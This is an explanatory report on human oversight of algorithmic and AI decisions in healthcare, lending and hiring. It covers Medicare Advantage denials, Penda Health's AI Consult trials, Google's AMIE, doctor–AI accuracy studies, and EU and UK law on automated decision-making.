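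Independent doctors can measure the error rate by reviewing a random sample of refusals. The US health department's inspector general did this for prior authorisation requests that large Medicare Advantage insurers refused in one week of June 2019. In 13% of the sampled refusals, the request met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 90%, but the review did not test nH Predict or decisions to end a stay.

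Winning an appeal did not always prevent another refusal. One former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could start another review. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals and lost the third. The day after he got home, his wife called an ambulance, and he spent three weeks in hospital with meningitis. NaviHealth said repeated refusals can be justified, for example when a ramp that the patient needed at home has been installed.

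### Rules about who decides

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on "the circumstances of the specific individual". They may not use an algorithm that ignores those circumstances. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told STAT that insurers may use software to predict a length of stay but cannot end care because of the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.

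California went further with SB 1120, in force since January 2025. It allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, to decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and an insurer's tool may not base its determination solely on group data. The last provision seems to fit nH Predict closely. But federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 mainly protects Californians with other kinds of insurance.

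Both sets of rules specify who must decide and what they must consider, but neither limits how many cases a reviewer handles in a day or stops an insurer from judging its staff by how closely stays match a prediction. UnitedHealth says its doctors already assessed each patient individually before the federal rule took effect, in which case the rule would change little. If the former employees are right, the company could formally comply by having a doctor open the file on the predicted day.

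### Medicare's own experiment with AI screening

On January 1, 2026, CMS brought a similar arrangement to traditional Medicare in six states. Under the pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), doctors need prior authorisation for procedures such as steroid injections in the spine, nerve stimulation and some back surgery. Private companies screen the requests and may use AI, but a human clinician must review every denial.

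The argument for the WISeR pilot is that traditional Medicare pays for each service, which encourages doctors to order too many. Yaver (2026) acknowledges this incentive in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* but argues that the pilot delays care for the patients who need it most.

The screening companies also have an incentive to deny requests. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that they can earn a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a payment. They lose that share if the patient wins an appeal, but this is a weak safeguard if few people appeal. At the appeal rates in Medicare Advantage, a company would keep its share for about 90% of its denials.

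The launch went badly. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients call the trial "horrendous". Between January and March, CMS sent letters to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable patterns of denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records of the programme. Those records show widespread delays and include reports of harm to patients, according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026).

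WISeR reduced the use of the procedures it targeted. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett of the programme's first six months. Compared with other states, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% and other targeted services by about 20%, while services outside the programme did not change significantly. The data included patients without Medicare, so the drop among Medicare patients may have been larger.

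These procedures often do little good, so much of the reduction may be welcome. But the count doesn't distinguish useless operations that clinicians rightly refused from useful ones that doctors gave up requesting. CMS would need to track how patients fared without the procedures to tell the two apart.

### What makes a final choice nominal

NaviHealth's doctors and WISeR's clinicians have formal authority over every refusal. Several conditions can make their choice nominal, and they are worse in combination.

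A narrow margin is the most visible of these. The wildfire game showed that it isn't always harmful, but NaviHealth has published no test of its 1% margin comparable to the one used to set the game's limits. Medicare's rules also entitle patients to an individual decision.

Performance targets can keep decisions within a narrow margin of the prediction even when the official rules set no margin. They also influence a case before it reaches the doctor who makes the final decision. If case managers stop asking for extensions, the doctor sees a file with no argument for more time and may sincerely agree with the prediction.

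Lack of time has a similar effect. The case manager with 27 patients had 40 during one recent week and said it was impossible to process everything correctly. A separate lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that its doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second. That is too fast to weigh a patient's circumstances, even if the law requires it.

Penalties for departing from the algorithm matter most when there is no similar penalty for following it when they shouldn't. Case managers risked discipline if they extended too many stays. Appeals also counted against them, which might have made them more careful about ending care early. But Lynch said her supervisor wanted to know whether she was asking patients why they appealed, and she came away thinking she should have explained the prediction to them better.

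A randomised test could show how much the prediction affects when coverage ends. For a randomly chosen group of patients, NaviHealth could hide the prediction from the case manager and the doctor, review the patients on a fixed schedule and leave them out of the performance targets. If their coverage ended at about the same time as everyone else's, that would support UnitedHealth's account. If they received many more days, that would show that the prediction and the targets based on it strongly influence the doctors' decisions.

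## AI warnings for clinicians who keep the final decision

NaviHealth's case managers said the company judged them by how closely patients' stays matched a prediction. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, also tracked how often its staff acted on an algorithm's output. But Penda's tool, AI Consult, only warned staff about possible mistakes in their work, and they could dismiss any warning with a click. AI Consult is one of the few medical uses of a language model that researchers have tested on a large scale with real patients.

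### How AI Consult checks a visit

Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a supervised year in practice. An earlier version of AI Consult gave feedback only when the officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the redesigned version, which runs in the background. When the officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medicines and moves on, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with instructions that include Kenyan treatment guidelines. A result comes back in about three seconds:

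- Green means no concerns, and the officer sees only a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient. The officer must acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but doesn't have to change anything.

Yellow is therefore plain advice, and red is a soft limit that takes very little effort to cross.

Penda had to decide when to show warnings. It first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also showed red alerts whenever the patient's history was incomplete. These alerts were so frequent that Penda relaxed the rule. Staff who see too many warnings start to ignore them, as nurses did with infusion pumps.

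AI Consult works only from what the clinical officer types, so it can remind the officer to examine a patient more carefully but can't listen to the heart itself. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch a sign she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

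### Fewer errors in the notes

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, which began in March, clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

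The paper also reports how many visits it took to prevent one error. Those figures imply that, with the tool, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The panel still found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where the final treatment check was green, compared with 68% where it was still red.

The raters saw only the notes, which is a weakness because AI Consult led officers to write longer ones. An officer who gave the same care but described it better would have scored higher. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

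Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. When called eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered the call.

One patient in each group died after the software had produced several red alerts. In the group without access, nobody could see the alerts. The patient in the group with access was an infant with low oxygen, and it is unclear whether the officer saw the alerts, because the pop-ups did not appear reliably in the first weeks.

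### What coaching changed

In February, when staff had the tool but little encouragement to use it, treatment errors were only 4% lower and diagnostic errors only 6% lower in the group with access, and neither difference was statistically significant. Penda found that clinicians were leaving many red alerts unresolved, although the alerts were generally good.

In March, Penda appointed respected colleagues in each clinic to coach the others. It also told clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. The share stayed around 40% in the group without access, where the software ran silently.

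Coaching probably helped, but Penda also made the tool faster and improved its instructions in February. The larger reduction in errors after February may be partly due to chance. The change falls just short of statistical significance for treatment and further short for diagnosis, based on a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals.

The measure Penda used for coaching has the same weakness as naviHealth's target, because it rewards agreement with the software. An officer can sometimes clear a red alert by adding a sentence to the notes without treating the patient differently. Penda offered recognition and did not threaten people's jobs, which presumably gave officers less reason to do this. A safer measure would count only alerts that a doctor had reviewed and found correct.

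### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began on April 22, 2025, four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, emergency care or a missed diagnosis.

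Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group. Neither comparison shows a clear effect. The plausible effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Some officers in the control group may also have learned from the tool during the earlier study, which would have made the groups more alike. The trial therefore suggests that a large short-term benefit is unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. As in the first study, reviewers rated the AI group's recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as better.

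Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's response justified in 28% of cases.

Unlike in the infusion pump example, false alarms cannot explain why officers so often ignored some or all of the advice. The experts, unlike the officers, had no queue of patients, so some of the advice may have been correct but not worth the time. The trial also offered no incentives to use the tool. Models much stronger than GPT-4o now exist and might catch errors it missed, but they won't help much if officers act on only part of the advice.

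A hard limit would force officers to obey every red alert, and about 40 in 1,000 of these alerts would push them towards care that experts considered unsafe or inappropriate. One clinician complained that the tool flagged injections even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Penda could instead ask for a short written reason when an officer dismisses a red alert, which would take more effort than a click but still let the officer give the injection.

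### An AI that may ask questions but not give advice

Google tested the reverse arrangement, in which the AI interviews the patient first and a doctor checks its work. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a version of AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, that questions patients by text but may not give them individual medical advice. A second AI program checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that suggest a diagnosis or treatment. For instance, when a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, AMIE answered that it could not discuss specific possibilities.

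AMIE then writes up the case, with a likely diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A doctor reads the write-up and the transcript, edits whatever seems wrong, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. This guardrail restricts only the AI, so the doctor can change anything.

The researchers compared AMIE with early-career doctors and with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all working under the same restriction. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 82% of cases, compared with 53% for the doctors and 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors, who normally examine patients and are not used to withholding advice. Reviewing a case took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study.

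Reviewing doctors accepted AMIE's message, often after editing it, in 93% of cases. They reliably removed details that AMIE had made up. But independent raters thought the doctors' edits improved the diagnosis in only 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Some of those edits only shortened the notes, for example by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis, so the raters may have been penalising brevity.

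At Penda, the officer has met the patient, but in Google's system the deciding doctor has only AMIE's interview to go on and so has little private information to add. Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts that real authority will move to the AI here, even though the doctor signs. A follow-up consultation is the doctor's best protection against deciding in name only, because it lets them ask what AMIE did not. A clinic that discouraged follow-ups to save time would remove most of that protection.

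### When the model does better alone

If doctors' edits make an AI's diagnosis worse more often than better, patients might be better off without the edits. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues. Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases, half of the doctors with GPT-4 and half with only conventional resources. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such research. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

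Later trials weakened one half of that finding by showing that AI can help doctors, but they have not shown that doctors improve on the AI. In Goh's second trial, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in written cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 they had built to work with doctors. Doctors with this assistant did better than doctors with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own view. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that they still showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

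Stronger models have not closed the gap between doctors who use AI and AI alone. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated with newer models) used real questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. In a randomised study of 101 doctors, those who could use GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those without AI, but still scored lower than many AI systems alone. They often left out the model's good suggestions. If they had included these, the combined plans would have beaten both the doctors' and the AI's, so the doctors evidently contributed something the model had missed.

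Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them change their own answers. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts imply that the AI alone was right 87.5% of the time, and that at least one of the two, doctor or AI, was right 94% of the time. A doctor who always knew which to trust would therefore have been clearly more accurate than the AI alone.

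The sources made that judgement harder in some cases. When doctors had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought the sources did not support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought the sources did. The difference is large, though the numbers are small. In a separate randomised trial, *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), doctors with AI were more accurate than those with only an internet search, but when they were wrong, they were more often highly confident.

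The objection is now well supported for written cases. It matches Vaccaro and colleagues' finding, across many kinds of task, that adding a person usually lowers accuracy when the AI performs better than the person.

### Written cases and real patients

A written case already contains facts that somebody had to find. Ranji argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that drawing a diagnosis out of incomplete and unstructured information is a central clinical skill, and that clinicians still do it better than AI. A patient may not mention the symptom that matters, and a doctor may notice it only during an examination. The AI in these trials did not have to find such facts, so its scores overstate what it could do without a clinician.

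AI is getting closer to doctors at interviewing patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE questioned real patients at a primary care clinic before their appointments. Its diagnoses and plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors, although it could only chat by text and had no access to medical records. That is a much stronger result than a high score on a written case, but it doesn't extend to what a doctor learns by listening to a chest or pressing on an abdomen. Njeri's patient, for example, could not have typed that his heart made a whooshing sound.

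Neither Penda study had a group in which the AI decided alone, so the studies cannot show whether the officers' choices improved on its advice. In the reviewed red alerts, the advice was usually better than what the officers did. But the software had found a problem in all of those cases, so they provide little evidence about the many visits where it found none. For now, the case for leaving the decision to a clinician is strongest when the clinician collects facts in person and weakest when a doctor only reads what an AI has written.

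### Fewer growths found without AI

Clinicians can only correct an AI if they keep the skill to do so. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors at four Polish centres had lost skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it.

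The researchers compared 1,443 examinations done without AI in about the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with an average of almost 28 years in practice.

The researchers suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less focused and less motivated when they work without it. This explanation seems more likely than a true loss of ability, because three months is a short time to forget a skill built over decades. If they are right, the effect might disappear quickly once doctors know they cannot count on AI help.

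However, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the same time, on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more rushed, and nobody recorded how long they spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop, but the reason for the examination was missing from the records in more than a third of cases.

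The examinations with AI are a further reason for doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also below the original 28.4%. If the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, that would explain both low rates, and AI would still have raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. If the doctors had become worse, AI did not fully make up for the loss. The study can't show which explanation is correct.

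Other evidence, however, suggests that clinicians can learn from AI rather than lose skills. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study of AI in colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings reassuring. At Penda, the share of visits in which the software's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and hardly changed among the others. The clinicians with the tool seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes, or at least to write notes that did not trigger an alert.

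When the warning arrives may explain some of the difference. AI Consult gives feedback after the officer has thought about the case and written something down, while the colonoscopy software marks a growth as the doctor is still looking for it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it is a reason to prefer warnings that come after a person's own judgement.

### Why lost skill matters

Suppose an AI misses 100 dangerous problems in a year, and clinicians catch 60 of them on their own. The other 40 harm patients. If the clinicians' skill declines and they catch only 30, the number that harm patients rises to 70, even though the AI is no worse. The clinic may not notice, because the AI still catches most problems and the overall results look good.

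Lost skill also distorts comparisons between people and AI. Budzyń and colleagues point out that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in colonoscopy if the participating doctors had already become worse at working without it. A hospital that relied on such a trial could conclude that its doctors add little, give them fewer decisions, and so weaken their skills further.

A clinic could reasonably accept some loss if the AI were always available and patients did better overall, but the Polish figures do not show such an improvement. The question will soon matter at Penda too. Korom told TIME, "We probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this." Penda can already run the software silently, so it could hide the yellow warnings from experienced users on randomly chosen days, keep the red ones for safety, and have doctors compare the notes. If officers made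 more mistakes on those days than colleagues who had never used the tool, Penda would know they had come to depend on it.

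## European law on the person who decides

Penda chose to leave the final decision to its clinical officers. Organisations in Europe do not always have that choice. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions that software makes alone. Both laws are easiest to apply when a system proposes an answer and a person accepts or rejects it. It is less clear how they apply when an algorithm only narrows the options.

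### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many that sort job applicants, score borrowers or assist judges. Providers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
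- stop the system.

A separate article of the Act requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority (CNIL), Barot (2024) says that this oversight must offer "a genuine alternative to the AI system's output".

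Hard limits can conflict with the power to override. Spanish police officers, for example, can raise a VioGén risk level but not lower it. The Act's high-risk list includes police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, so VioGén could fall under Article 14 if its fixed formula counts as AI. The ministry could argue that the article requires the power to override only "as appropriate and proportionate", and that a one-way override is proportionate because underestimating the risk can be fatal.

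Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed it, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The duties now start on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, companies had worried about the original date because they lacked technical standards and guidance.

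### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

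A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each refusal. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked for the data behind it, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its clients chose whom to lend to.

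The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include calculating a probability, and software had calculated this one. The score significantly affected borrowers because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when it was too low. The Court also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

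The judgment rests on the German court's factual finding about how heavily banks relied on scores, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. This is narrower than Barot's account, in which the Court found the bank employees' involvement not meaningful because they never contested the score. The Court did not examine what the employees did, so a lender whose staff often departed from the score might get a different result. The Court also did not assess the quality of the score, so even an excellent score that banks were right to follow would count as a decision.

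Regulators have an easier case when no person is involved. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million in August 2026 because its software had suspended drivers, sometimes permanently, over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The regulator's deputy chair said, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber has ended the practice and appealed the fine.

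### When a limit counts as a decision

The SCHUFA judgment was about a score, so applying it to limits is an inference, but its reasoning applies well to hard limits. For example, an algorithm might set a maximum loan for each applicant and let a loan officer lend any amount up to it.

- If her maximum is zero, the officer signs the refusal, but the algorithm has made the decision.
- If her maximum is €8,000, the officer decides how much of that to lend. The algorithm alone has decided that she cannot have €20,000.
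- If her maximum is €50,000, the limit makes no difference to her, and the officer decides.

The same system can therefore make an automated decision about one applicant but not the next, depending on whether the limit removed an option that mattered to that person. Similarly, if an algorithm picks 20 of 500 job applicants for a manager to interview, the manager decides only about those 20, because the algorithm has already rejected the other 480.

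With a soft limit, the result depends on how officers use it. If they exceed the maximum for 5 of the 500 applicants who want more, the limit holds 99% of the time, which seems to fit "almost all cases". If they exceed it for 150, it holds 70% of the time, and a court might well conclude that the officers decide. The CJEU set no percentage. It also didn't say how far it would help the bank if officers reviewed every case carefully but usually agreed with the limit.

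A limit that people set themselves may not count as an automated decision. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK data protection regulator's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), gives the example of a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. The software only applies a choice that a person has already made. By that reasoning, a bank's fixed rule against any loan above €50,000 would not be an automated decision, but a maximum that an algorithm calculates from Ana's payment history would be.

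If a limit does count as a decision, the bank can still use it under one of the exceptions. But when Ana then asks for human intervention, the bank needs someone who can exceed the limit, such as a supervisor. So front-line officers can be bound by the limit, but there should be a way to exceed it on appeal.

### What regulators mean by meaningful involvement

Under UK law, a decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The version for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), took full effect in its amended form on February 5, 2026. It also requires anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person.

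Under the ICO's draft, human involvement is meaningful only if a person reviews the decision while it can still be changed and has the authority to change it. The person must also understand the system's logic and limitations and take the relevant facts into account. Every decision needs this review, so spot checks are not enough, and neither is having helped to design the system. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

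The ICO has also looked at how employers use recruitment software. Most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice many decisions were solely automated. In its example, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager studies the green candidates but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. This supports applying the SCHUFA reasoning to shortlists, since the tool does little more than narrow the pool of candidates.

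EPIC, a US privacy group, fears that the guidance leaves a "massive loophole" when a person acts only on the system's conclusion. The red-candidate example suggests that the ICO would not accept this as a human decision. But a lack of real human judgement can be hard to prove, because a rejection after ten minutes' thought and one after a glance can leave the same record. UK employers can also let software decide alone if they provide safeguards such as the right to contest the result.

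The most practical advice comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests a maximum workload per shift, which the US Medicare rules on refusing care do not set. It also suggests letting reviewers halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, planting errors to keep them alert, and periodically testing how they decide without the system. The checklist is for self-assessment and does not settle whether an institution complies with the law.

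Barot prefers to have the person form a view before seeing the system's output, or to have the person and the system assess the case separately and a third party settle disagreements. People who have already made up their minds may not want to change them, however. The person normally sees a shortlist before choosing, but an organisation could show it afterwards, as Ujué Agudo proposed for VioGén's scores.

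### Reasons for a human decision other than accuracy

If an algorithm makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases and an official makes 70, requiring the official to decide leads to 20 more wrong decisions. Anyone who supports the requirement therefore needs reasons that outweigh those extra mistakes.

One reason to have a person decide is responsibility. An official can answer questions about a decision, and can be ashamed of it or lose their job over it. But an organisation can also answer for its software, as the Uber fine shows. Responsibility requires somebody to be answerable, which is not quite the same as requiring a person to decide every case.

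People also need reasons they can contest. OQ could not dispute weights she was not allowed to see. An official can explain a refusal and listen to the reply. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that organisations themselves may struggle to explain what a complex system did. However, officials sometimes give reasons other than their real ones, and a short published formula is easier to check than an official's memory. This argument for a human decision is therefore strongest when the system is secret or complicated.

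Respect for individual circumstances is harder to replace. In 2020, the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm based on schools' past results to standardise grades. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The teachers may have been too generous, so a lower grade was not necessarily wrong. But a strong student at a weak school could fairly object to a grade that depended on earlier students' results, even if such grades were accurate on average.

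Legitimacy concerns who has the right to exercise power over others. Barot notes that French law excludes court decisions based on automated processing. A defendant might accept a sentence from a legally appointed judge but reject the same sentence from a program. Legitimacy is a much weaker reason to have a person decide on a small loan than on a prison term. A judge who signs whatever the program proposes also gives it unwarranted authority.

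A right of appeal to a person could satisfy some of these demands while leaving the first decision to software. But it only works if people use it, and few patients in US Medicare Advantage plans appeal. Hard limits that nobody can lift weaken all four reasons. An officer who cannot exceed Ana's maximum cannot explain it or adjust it to her circumstances, and should not be held responsible for it.

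### Why oversight rules might protect faulty systems

In 2022, the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. The policies then do harm, because an agency or vendor can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who supervises it.

Green would instead require an agency to show, before deploying an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then be able to review the case before the agency could go ahead. A person could still make the decision, but the agency could not assume that the person would catch the algorithm's mistakes. Similarly, under the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human correction should not go into use.

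Besides the human oversight required by Article 14, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and test for accuracy, which answers part of Green's objection. But Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that neither law adequately addresses the quality of oversight. A provider could test its software thoroughly without knowing whether the person supervising it notices errors.

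The supervisor may also take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers, as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver watched television on her phone. Investigators criticised her inattention, but also found that Uber had not done enough to make sure she was watching the road. Prosecutors charged her but not the company. She had clearly neglected her job, but people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works.

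People who choose within an algorithm's limits are exposed in the same way, because a loan customer, for example, meets the loan officer but never sees the limits. Barot concludes that the organisation using a system and the company that designed it should share responsibility.

### How well people catch wrong and unfair outputs

In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they were told came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions presumably improved accuracy. Measuring the harm would also require the radiologists' accuracy without any suggestion.

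A 2021 study of 220 clinicians did include such a comparison. The clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, sometimes with a machine's recommendation. Overall, they did about as well with the recommendation as without it, and worse than the machine alone. When the recommendation was wrong, they did worse than with no recommendation, particularly if it came with a simple, readable explanation. This casts some doubt on the idea that explanations make oversight work.

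Trust in machines may be only part of the problem. Barot describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors received advice written by people but labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. The more expert doctors thought less of the "AI" advice, yet bad advice made their diagnoses worse whichever label it had. Making overseers aware of automation bias, as Article 14 requires, may therefore not be enough. People can also trust algorithms too little. In a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer human forecasts, even when those forecasts had up to twice the error.

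Unfair outputs seem at least as hard to correct. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Those advised by an AI designed to reduce bias were no more likely to follow its recommendations than those advised by an AI without that design. Participants also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. In a laboratory study of predictions about reoffending, Green and a colleague found that participants did worse than the algorithm advising them and could not judge their own performance or the algorithm's. Participants' prejudices also amplified the algorithm's bias.

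Together, the experiments support Green's doubts about oversight by people who get little more than a recommendation, but they tested algorithms that give advice rather than ones that limit what the person can choose.

### Training, time and authority

Defenders of oversight reply that these failures come from bad working conditions. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) list four things an overseer needs: a way to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to use both, and intentions that fit the role. Many overseers lack several of them. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they could get. Advisers could change the category, but EDPS reports that they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidelines. Some managers discouraged or forbade changes.

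Some evidence suggests that training helps. Mozannar and colleagues showed people selected examples of when an AI was reliable and when it was confident but wrong, and these people became better at deciding when to rely on it. The task was answering questions about short texts, which is very different from deciding whether somebody gets a loan.

More time per case also helps, but at ten minutes each, reviewing 1,000 cases takes 167 hours. If 20 outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches half of them, each correction takes almost 17 hours of work. That may be worthwhile when a mistake would make someone lose their benefits, but few lenders would spend that long on small loans. At 30 seconds a case, the review takes about 8 hours, and the reviewer may catch almost nothing.

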